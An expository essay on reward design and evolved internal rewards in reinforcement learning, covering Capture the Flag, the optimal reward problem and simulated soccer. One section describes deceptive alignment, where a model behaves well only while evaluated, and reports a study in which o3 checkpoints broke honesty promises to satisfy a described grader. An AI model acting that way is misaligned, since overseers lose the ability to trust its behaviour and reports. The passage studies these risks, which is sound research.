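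A potential-based reward for carrying the flag would avoid the problem. Let Φ be w while the agent holds the flag and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 0.99w for picking up the flag, loses 0.01w for each further step it holds the flag, and loses w when it no longer has the flag, whether because of a tag or a capture. The discounted total is zero in both cases. None of the thirteen events is a step spent carrying the flag, so the search could not have reproduced this scheme.

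The result can be much worse when the intermediate step is easier to repeat than a flag pick-up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an environment with three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with zero reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward M before returning to the common state. Suppose the designer instead gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is 20 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps, going to the goal earns about 0.21 per step under the designer's reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

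The long wait after each success makes the intermediate state so attractive there. The flag loop saves an agent only 100 of 300 steps, so looping beats capturing only if the reward for a pick-up is more than twice the reward for a capture.

Both works consider a reward based on how much future reward a state leads to. Klassen points out that using this value as the potential Φ makes learning easy and does not change the best policy. Marklund and colleagues show that using the same value as an ordinary reward can ruin the policy. The potential-based version rewards the agent only when the value increases and takes that reward away when the value drops, so the agent gains nothing by staying in a high-value state.

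### Scale, discounting and entropy

Multiplying all thirteen weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so a weight's size matters to the objective only relative to the other weights. A capture weight of 6 with a pick-up weight of 1 sets the same priorities as 3 with 0.5, provided the other weights halve too.

Scale can still matter in training. Larger rewards produce larger updates to the network, much as a higher learning rate does. They also compete with the *entropy bonus*, an extra term in many training objectives that favours policies whose actions are more varied. Suppose the agent has a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and the objective is the expected reward plus α times the entropy of its choices. The best policy picks the better action with probability

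1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1/α)).

With α = 1 this is 73%. If both rewards double, it rises to 88%, as it would if α were halved. Doubling the rewards therefore changes the best policy for this combined objective, even though the actions stay in the same order when ranked by reward.

The Capture the Flag agents started with an entropy cost between 0.0005 and 0.01, which population-based training tuned along with the reward weights. One agent could start with a reward weight a hundred times larger than another's and an entropy cost twenty times smaller, so the ratio of reward weight to entropy cost could differ by a factor of 2,000. Two agents with the same relative reward weights could therefore have had rather different objectives in practice.

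The discount factor is also part of the objective. The last two rows of the table have identical weights, but capturing is better with γ = 0.99 and looping is better with γ = 0.999. Looping allows more circuits in a match, and only a far-sighted agent gives the later ones much weight. DeepMind kept γ fixed for Capture the Flag, but *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used the search to evolve a separate discount factor for each reward channel in simulated soccer. In such a system, the reward weights alone don't determine which behavior earns the most discounted internal reward.

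### A reward that the agent can observe

The Capture the Flag agents received their last reward as an input, so the reward weights also affected what information the network received. This input could reflect events outside the agent's view, such as a teammate picking up the flag on the other side of the map.

How much information the reward carries depends on the weights. If a teammate's pick-up gives a reward of 0.5 and a teammate's return gives 2, the network can learn to tell them apart, but it can't do so from the reward alone if both give 1. Mutations that made the weights differ could therefore have helped agents win by making events easier to identify, even if the mutations did not improve what the agents were rewarded for. Nobody has measured how large this effect was, but it makes it harder to interpret an evolved weight as a priority.

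The two invariance results also have exceptions when the agent receives its reward as an input. Doubling all of a trained agent's reward weights would double that input, which might change its behaviour without any further learning. The potential-based theorem assumes that a shaping reward doesn't change the agent's observations. If the potential depended on where hidden opponents were, the reward would give the agent information about their positions, and a different policy might become best.

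An agent can use its reward in this way without pursuing it. The number that follows a pick-up could just be a cue to head home. The network also learned to predict its future internal reward, because the training method uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The network therefore contained information about reward, but a separate output produced its actions without searching for the highest prediction.

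### Whether trained policies pursue their reward

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argued that training for one objective can produce a network that itself optimises for a different one. The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and to different behaviour later. In the most worrying version, called deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during evaluation because this serves its other objective, and stops behaving well when the evaluation ends.

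Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming by default that a trained agent pursues reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations that led to it were probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward at all. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

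Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek high reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people treat this as their main aim. The argument applies to both loops of population-based training. The inner loop selects for internal reward and the outer loop selects for winning, but neither guarantees a policy that pursues what it was selected for.

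Turner later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions and have no model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, cites gwern's objection that many other reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. A clear example is a program that simulates possible moves and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. The Capture the Flag agents used a policy-gradient method and did no such planning, so Turner's argument covers them.

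Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give a more general reply in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They expect training to favour any motivation that produces behaviour which helps the motivation persist. Such motivations include seeking reward, pursuing a long-term aim while earning reward only to survive training, and a collection of narrower habits that together earn the maximum reward. Their case for reward-seeking is that separate habits fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas an agent that works out what earns reward can succeed in all of them. More varied training therefore increases the pressure towards reward-seeking.

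They note that pure reward-seekers are no longer the fittest when something besides reward affects selection, such as developers testing a model before release. The outer loop of population-based training adds this kind of selection. An agent that pursued internal reward through the flag loop would do well in the inner loop, but the outer loop would tend to overwrite its network with one that wins. An agent that pursued winning, or whose habits both earned reward and won matches, could survive both loops.

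Behaviour in training often doesn't show which of these an agent is, so researchers have looked for situations where the explanations predict different actions. The best recent evidence for reward-seeking comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of a saved model on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

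A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, but 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's behaviour therefore depended heavily on which grader the documents described, and this dependence grew during reinforcement learning. The 9% is especially relevant to Turner's definition, because the model mostly gave up completing the task when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

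The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please, which gives the method some support. It does not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both sets lowered the early model's rate of broken promises.

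These results are hard to reconcile with a broad claim that reinforcement learning never produces reward-seeking. They conflict less with Turner's essay, which explicitly did not analyse the effect of language-model pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning can then strengthen computations about them. The Capture the Flag agents, by contrast, started from random networks and trained only on the game.

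For agents of that kind, the closest evidence concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. Random maps reduce this risk but do not remove it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward across environments, and demonstrates it in randomly varied grid worlds. Capture the Flag training also averaged over random maps. The paper finds that training to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best possible result protects better, although current methods did not always find policies that do this.

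The evidence on the Capture the Flag agents fits a set of learned tendencies about flags, bases and opponents better than a general pursuit of reward. Jaderberg and colleagues could use the network's internal activity to tell, for example, whether both flags were away from their bases. Some neurons tracked a single fact, such as whether a teammate held the flag. Once an agent had found the entrances to the two bases, it mainly recalled memories formed there. This evidence doesn't rule out a policy that also pursued its reward input, since nobody reported a test that distinguished the two explanations.

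An evolved reward adds a further difficulty, because it changes while the agent is still learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents by placing pairs of objects in new mazes and recording which one each agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. After the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when those features no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could change the final preferences considerably.

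In Capture the Flag, the reward for picking up the enemy flag fell during training. If preferences persist there as they did in the mazes, the finished agents may have been more drawn to the flag than expected from their final reward weights. The effect could well be weaker, because the goal in the mazes changed abruptly, while the evolved weights changed in steps of 20% and picking up the flag was always rewarded.

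## Why a reward that differs from the goal can serve it better

An agent can win more often when it is rewarded for something other than winning, because real agents learn imperfectly and some rewards are easier to learn from. The clearest demonstrations come from small grid worlds, where researchers could try thousands of rewards and see which one produced the most successful agents.

### The optimal reward problem

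In most reinforcement learning, a single reward both guides the agent and measures how well it did. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave these jobs to two different functions. A fitness measure scores the agent's whole life, and the internal reward only has to produce an agent that scores well. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same idea, define the *optimal reward* by a formula that amounts to

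r* = arg max over r in R of E [ F(h) ], where m ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), m⟩.

- A is the learning agent, including its algorithm and settings, and A(r) is that agent when it trains on reward r.
- R is the set of candidate rewards.
- m is an environment, drawn at random from the distribution P.
- h is the agent's history, meaning everything it observes and does during one life in m.
- F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and lives.

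A brute-force search tests every candidate reward by training new agents with it in many random environments and averaging their fitness, then keeps the reward with the highest average. Fitness F is measured over an agent's whole life, including the early period when it is still learning, so a reward that helps agents learn quickly can beat one that would eventually lead to better behaviour. The outer loop in Capture the Flag is a rough search of this kind, with winning as the fitness measure.

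R always includes a *fitness-based reward*, which is given only for events that raise fitness, so by definition the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to show whether it does better, and by how much.

### Paying an agent to drink

In the first experiment, the agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One random corner has food and another has water, and both stay in place for the agent's 75,000-step life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

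The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates, and this one was best:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
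| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the last two rows matter most. A drink raises a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step until thirst returns, which adds up to 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.37 in discounted reward. The agent starts to receive this extra reward as soon as it drinks, even if it has not yet learned that drinking makes eating possible.

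Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst in this way. Fitness was quite sensitive to the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

Part of a reward's advantage can come from the exploration it causes rather than from which behaviour it favours. A fitness-based reward of 0.5 for eating and −0.01 for every other step has the same best policy as one of 0.51 and 0, because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the agent's initial estimates are close to 0, so under the first reward each action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, and it explores. The second reward doesn't have this effect. In the experiment, the best fitness-based reward that gave 0 for ordinary steps did very poorly, and Singh and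 colleagues suspect that the lack of this exploration is the reason.

### Paying an agent to open boxes

The next experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. The box is then fully open and empty. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

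There were two versions. In the *constant* version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the *step* version, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The search covered 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes. The best ones were:

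| State of the agent and boxes | Constant | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other not open | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, neither box open | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both rewards favour opening a box even if the agent gets no food from it. The constant version gives the half-open state a positive reward, while the step version gives it a negative reward that is less negative than the alternatives. Under the step reward, agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learning the route between them. When food appeared, they began to collect it at an almost steady rate, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes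 leads to food.

The better reward also taught agents a better way to eat. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so the most productive agents ran back and forth. With the fitness-based reward, agents mostly waited near one box for it to close. Here too, some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less.

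### Paying an agent to explore

Singh and colleagues then tested a different kind of learner, which builds a model of its environment from experience and plans with it at every step. The agent moves through a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

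The candidate rewards had two components, one for eating and one for *recency*. The recency component is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state, so it is close to 1 when the agent has not taken that action in that state for a long time. The results are averages over 200 environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms in 10,000 steps |
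|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Rewarding the agent only for eating, which was the designers' goal, worked much worse than giving no reward at all. The agent plans with a model based on the false assumption that its current observation is the full state of the world. It therefore expects food in places where it once found some, and gets stuck. The best reward gives almost seven times as much for a fully novel action as for a meal, so the agent keeps searching the corridors systematically. It still has to include some reward for eating, or the agent would walk over worms without eating them.

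### The argument and its premises

The experiments support an argument that does not depend on grid worlds:

1. A learner often fails to find the policy that is best for its reward, because its life is short, its memory is incomplete or it can't plan far ahead.
2. The events that count towards fitness are often too rare or too late to learn from.
3. Some intermediate events lead to fitness in most of the environments the agent might face. The location of the water varies, for example, but the need for it does not.
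4. A reward can pay for these events when they happen, and a search that compares whole lives can find out how much to pay.

A limited learner may therefore reach higher fitness with such a reward than with fitness itself as the reward. The third premise is the most likely to fail, because it depends on the environments staying similar. The fourth requires someone to include the right events among the candidates. For example, a search over hunger and thirst alone could not have found the recency reward.

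Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, would not have been enough in these experiments, where the reward had to permanently change what the agent preferred to do. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which the agent gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might therefore wear off before the food arrived. In the corridors, more learning would not help either, because the agent cannot represent what it needs to remember.

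This freedom also makes such rewards riskier than potential-based shaping. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) rewarded the agent for being in states that lead to high future reward, the kind of reward that Marklund and colleagues warn against. In a simple grid with three rooms, this did worse than a random negative reward, apparently because the agent found a loop of high-reward states and followed it instead of going to the goal. The agent did well when Dabney and Barto instead rewarded changes in this value, as potential-based shaping does.

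### What happens when the learner has no limits

If limited learning explains the advantage, removing the limits should remove it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the same three corridors, but the agent could now see the worm, and reaching it never required looking more than eight steps ahead. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mix of eating and recency.

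At depth 0 the agent didn't plan, so it behaved randomly whatever the reward. At depth 8 or more, the reward for eating alone produced optimal behaviour. At depths in between, the mixed reward helped a great deal. In some cases an agent with the best reward did at least as well as one that had the fitness-based reward and looked two steps further ahead.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the gap closes for unlimited agents in general, because such agents can already maximise whatever the designer cares about. In the version with hidden worms, they also compared the forgetful agent with a less limited one that could keep track of the corridors it had checked. Over 200,000 steps, the forgetful agent with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, about 65% of the 0.1153 eaten by the agent with memory.

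They also tried Acrobot, a standard control problem that they had not designed. The agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line, and the goal is to do this in as few steps as possible. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at each step. It beat the usual reward of −1 per step for every version of the learner except the one with the crudest representation of the arm's position and speed.

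The conjecture concerns an agent on its own. When other players can tell what someone wants, an unusual preference can be useful even to a perfect reasoner. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner because people are more willing to cooperate with someone who is visibly reluctant to cheat. The Capture the Flag agents could not see one another's reward weights, so the case for evolving their rewards rests mainly on their limits as learners.

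### Why people care about food as well as offspring

Economists have asked the same question about people. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so why do people want food for its own sake, and not only as a means to having descendants? Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, answer that evolution and the individual have different information. A long evolutionary history has established that fatty food is valuable, but only the individual can find out where food is today.

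Their model has a principal, which stands for natural selection, and an agent, which stands for a person. The principal receives a signal s about the state of the world, σ, and chooses the agent's utility function, a number for how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent receives a different signal, t, and picks the action x with the highest expected utility. The principal cannot tell the agent what s is. In one example, fitness is

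y = −(x − σ)²,

so the best action is the one closest to σ. Let λ be the share of the total precision that comes from the principal's signal. With both signals in hand, the best choice is x = λs + (1 − λ)t. The agent makes exactly this choice if its utility is

U = y − [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] (x − s)².

Suppose x is how much fatty food a person eats. Evolutionary history suggests 8, the person's own evidence suggests 4, and the historical signal is three times as precise, so λ is 0.75 and the best choice is 7. A person who wanted only offspring would have only their own evidence to go on and would choose 4. The second term makes them want fatty food for its own sake, so they choose 7 without knowing why that amount is good for them.

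The second term disappears when λ is 0, which happens when the person's own information is infinitely more precise. A person who already knew s would not need the term either. This parallels the result for planning depth, although Rayo and Robson's agent reasons perfectly and lacks only information. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that someone who fully understood how the world works would do better by maximising only expected descendants than by also valuing food and sex.

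Rayo and Robson use a hike across Baffin Island to illustrate how the strength of a desire or fear may depend on the quality of the inherited information. Rivers are a greater danger overall than polar bears on this hike, but hikers worry more about bears. A strong fixed fear of bears works well because hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, though, and are better placed to judge those reasons themselves.

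### Simulations in which rewards evolved

Exhaustive search becomes impractical when a reward depends on more than a few things, so researchers have also let rewards evolve. In a 1991 simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman put agents in a grid world with plants to eat, trees for shelter and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. One network chose the agent's actions and learned during its life, while the other evaluated the agent's situation and provided the signal for that learning. Agents that stayed alive could reproduce, and they were not scored in any other way. Populations that combined learning and evolution lasted longer than those with only one.

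In 2008, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and Christensen used a genetic algorithm to evolve shaping rewards together with settings such as the learning rate. Population-based training later did something similar for Capture the Flag. Singh and colleagues call the 2008 work the most similar to their own. They say that it improved the agents' performance, but that its focus on shaping rewards meant it could only speed up learning, not change which policy was best.

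In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) returned to the same world of food and water and used genetic programming to evolve small computer programs that each computed a reward. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly more. Niekum also added two or four irrelevant random numbers as inputs, which slowed the search relatively little.

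Methods other than evolution can also be practical. Dabney and Barto calculated how small changes in the reward would affect fitness and used this to improve the reward step by step. In the same food-and-water world, their method took only minutes to come close to the reward found by exhaustive search. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used a related method to adjust the reward during the agent's life.

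The simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, is closer to biology. Agents move around a two-dimensional world, gain energy from food and lose it by moving. More energy makes an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child inherits its parent's reward weights with random changes but starts with a new random policy network, so it has to learn everything else itself. The reward is

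r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of the movement).

Both weights start near 0 and can become positive or negative. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive and usually above 4. Kanagawa and Doya had expected a small penalty for movement, since moving uses energy, and this evolved in three of five runs. In the other two, agents evolved a large bonus for moving, even though selection used the same measure. They guess that the bonus gets newborn agents to explore before they have eaten anything, although it may make experienced agents waste energy.

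The weights also depended on the surroundings. When food was plentiful, they hardly evolved, presumably because agents could survive without learning much. When the food moved from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

A later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), added predators. Prey generally evolved a negative reward for predators, but sometimes they evolved a positive one along with a reward for being near other prey. In one recurring pattern, a sociable group with little fear lived alongside a more fearful group that later replaced it. Predators that hunted better strengthened the evolution of fear, but prey did not evolve a fear of stationary pitfalls. Evolution therefore doesn't always produce a penalty for a danger that reduces fitness.

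### When the learner or the environment changes

The optimal reward depends on the agent A and the distribution P, and a change in either can make it a bad reward. If the worm in the corridor experiment always reappeared in the same spot, an agent that stayed there and ate at every step would earn 0.147 per step, because the recency component is 0 when the agent repeats the same action in the same state. A ten-step tour of the grid would earn 0.989 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.89 per step without any eating. The reward that yielded 409 worms in the original experiment would therefore draw the agent away from unlimited food.

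Improving the learner can cause the same problem. An agent with perfect memory and unlimited foresight would eat the most if it were rewarded only for eating. With the old reward, it would use its extra ability to find better tours. A designer who upgrades an agent but keeps its evolved reward could therefore make it worse at achieving the goal.

Sorg and colleagues found a case where rewards transferred well. They built two worlds, each with one place where the agent's model was wrong. The first had a dark room with two locations the agent couldn't tell apart, and the second had a fan that blew the agent away from the food. The candidate rewards combined terms for eating, trying unfamiliar actions and the error of the agent's own model. The researchers found the best reward for each world and tried it in the other.

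| Reward | Food per step, dark room | Food per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded version of both | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Optimal | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both rewards penalized model error heavily, so the agents learned to take a longer route. The exact weights hardly mattered. But the learner was identical in both worlds and had a similar weakness in each, so a reward for avoiding that weakness had a good chance of working in both. The table gives less reason to expect this when the reward depends on particular objects or the agent later acquires a better model.

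Another response is to keep changing the reward. Bailey (2025) argues in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that fixed rewards limit how well agents can adapt, and tests a method that updates the rewards as conditions change. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) suggest in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that brains might select among reward functions within a single lifetime, though they acknowledge that the mechanism is hypothetical. Population-based training also updates the reward, but only while the outer loop is running.

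### The comparison with human evolution

People are a familiar example of learners whose environment has changed since their rewards evolved. Rayo and Robson note that fertility fell as incomes rose, and that the inherited reward system may no longer serve reproduction best under modern conditions such as the availability of contraception. Some writers on AI safety warn that, just as selection for descendants produced people who enjoy sex and prevent pregnancy, selection for a designer's goal might produce agents that pursue what they were rewarded for and neglect the goal.

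Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (2022) that this compares the wrong things. People learned their values during their lives from rewards produced by their brains, and evolution never trained individuals on reproductive fitness. The mismatch between fitness and human values is therefore little evidence of how well a learner's values match its own reward. Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people will probably write an advanced AI's learning algorithm instead of leaving it to an evolution-like search. Training such a system would resemble one animal's life more than the history of a species.

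These are good objections to using human evolution as a model of ordinary AI training, which has no outer loop that selects rewards. They are weaker objections to comparing human evolution with evolved reward weights, where that outer loop exists. Pope's distinction is still useful, because contraception is mainly evidence that the gap between the fitness measure and the reward can grow when conditions change.

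Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes evolution as an outer loop that limits the errors of learning within a life. Such learning is fast but can go badly wrong if its reward is a poor guide. Evolution is slow and wasteful, but it selects on actual survival and reproduction, so it eventually removes learners whose rewards mislead them too much. Pain is one of his examples, since an animal can't decide to stop finding injury painful. This protection works only while selection continues and can keep up with changes.

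Evolved rewards can also work well in new conditions. Invasive species often thrive in places where they did not evolve, and the human population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion despite contraception. People may have far fewer children than they could, but their inherited desires have so far led to enough reproduction to sustain this growth. The human case can therefore count as a failure or a success of evolved rewards, depending on whether we compare people with ideal maximisers of fitness or with their own ancestors.

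Biology and population-based training also differ in what a successful individual passes on. Animals inherit a reward system but little of what their parents learned, so each newborn must be able to learn from those rewards almost from the beginning. In Capture the Flag, an agent that copied another's reward weights also received its trained network. A reward that only helps an already skilled agent improve could therefore spread through that population, even if it would be useless for training a new agent from scratch.

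## Whether selection moves the internal reward towards the goal

The reward that best helps an agent learn need not resemble the goal, so selecting agents for winning could give them rewards that bear no resemblance to winning. Liu and colleagues, however, wrote that the rewards of their simulated soccer players "align more with the team objective over time" as population-based training adjusts them. The weights in Capture the Flag broadly fit this idea, since the bonus for picking up the flag shrank and the penalty for opponents' captures grew. Soccer allows a better test because it has only four reward channels and it is fairly clear what agreement with the goal would look like.

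### Four reward channels for soccer

Each team has two players, and each player's body is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. Players can accelerate, turn and jump, and they kick the ball by spinning to hit it with an arm. A match ends when a team scores or after 45 seconds. Each player chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, or 900 times in a full match.

| Channel | What the player receives |
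|---|---|
| Scoring | A reward when its team scores |
| Conceding | A penalty when the other team scores |
| Running to the ball | Its own speed towards the ball at each step, or zero if it is moving away |
| Ball to goal | The ball's speed towards the opponents' goal at each step |

The outer loop tunes a separate reward weight α_j and discount factor γ_j for each channel j. If r_j,t is the reward from channel j at step t, the inner loop maximises

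J = E [ Σ_j α_j (r_j,0 + γ_j r_j,1 + γ_j² r_j,2 + …) ].

No channel rewards passing the ball or leaving it to a teammate. The reward for running to the ball works against teamwork, because both players can earn it at once by chasing the same ball.

The fitness measure is an Elo rating, which counts a draw as half a win. Since the first goal ends the match, a team's expected result is

½ + ½ [P(it scores) − P(it concedes)].

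A reward that matched this goal perfectly would give scoring and conceding equal weight, give the other two channels no weight, and apply no discounting. If the claim is right, the evolved rewards should move towards this pattern.

### How the soccer players inherit rewards

The population has 32 agents, and each match uses four of them, chosen at random. An agent first becomes eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames, and again after every further 400 million. The system then compares it with one other agent, also chosen at random. If its predicted chance of winning, based on the ratings, is below 47% (a gap of about 21 points), the agent copies the other's network. A match between equally rated sides changes a rating by only 0.05 points, so a lucky streak can't explain a gap that takes hundreds of results to build.

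For each reward weight, discount factor or other setting, the agent takes the other agent's value with a probability of one half and otherwise keeps its own. This mixing is known as *crossover*, and it differs from Capture the Flag, where the agent would copy all of the other's settings. After crossover, each setting has a 10% chance of changing by 20%. All four reward weights come from the same agent only one time in eight, so most copies end up with a combination that neither agent trained on.

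Crossover makes the evolved reward weights somewhat easier to interpret than those in Capture the Flag, because each weight has only a 50% chance of spreading along with a strong network. A weight is therefore less likely to become common just because of the network or learning rate it was paired with, although this can still happen.

### How the soccer rewards changed

The weight on running to the ball quickly fell relative to the others. Players' behaviour changed similarly, with their average speed towards the ball rising steeply at first and then gradually declining.

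The discount factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball to the goal rose during training, so players gave more weight to rewards further in the future. The discount factor for running to the ball fell once players had learned to move.

As with the flag loop, changing the discount factor γ can shift an agent's priorities even if the reward weights stay the same. For example, a goal 20 seconds away counts for 0.02 of its weight with γ = 0.99 and for 0.67 with γ = 0.999. A steady reward of 1 per step for running to the ball is worth 100 in discounted return with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.9. In the experiment, the weight and the discount factor for running to the ball both moved in the direction expected if the claim is true.

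The penalty for conceding, by contrast, shrank towards zero early in training and grew back only towards the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as learning to score first and to defend later. That is plausible, since a beginner concedes goals whatever it does and can learn little from a penalty it can't avoid. But conceding a goal hurts a team exactly as much as scoring one helps it, so for a good part of training this weight moved away from the true objective.

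The early fall is also too fast for mutation to explain. In the first 10 billion frames, an agent becomes eligible about 20 times, so a given weight mutates at most about twice on average. Two reductions of 20% would still leave 64% of the original penalty. Most of the drop must have come from copying agents that started with small penalties. Small penalties may have made these agents better, or the first strong agents may have had them by chance.

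Repeating the run would help tell these apart, because an important setting should evolve similarly each time. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random starts. They report that the entropy cost and the learning rate of the network that predicts future reward evolved consistently, but they draw no such conclusion about the reward weights.

The dense rewards also remained relevant. Liu and colleagues recorded how much future reward trained players predicted from each channel. The two speed rewards made up most of the prediction early in a match, but scoring and conceding made up most of it once one team had a clear advantage.

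### Passing without a reward for passing

The players also learned to cooperate. Teammates first crowded around the ball and later spread out across the pitch. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance.

Liu and colleagues also set up a situation in which passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. The table gives the number of successful passes and interceptions in the first five seconds, over 100 trials for each position of the teammate.

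| Training of the same agent | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion steps | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

Early in training, the player with the ball tried to dribble past the opponents regardless of where its teammate was. Later in training, it usually passed, and the teammate sometimes passed the ball back.

Another test changed the position of a teammate or opponent in a player's observations and measured how much the player's choice of action changed. The ball's position had the most influence throughout. The positions of other players gained influence from about 5 billion steps, when players began to run less directly at the ball.

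This shows that agents can learn to cooperate without a bonus for cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that changes in the rewards caused them to do so. The later agent had trained for 16 times as long against steadily improving opponents, and each goal rewarded both teammates from the beginning. Agents with fixed reward weights might also have learned that passing leads to goals.

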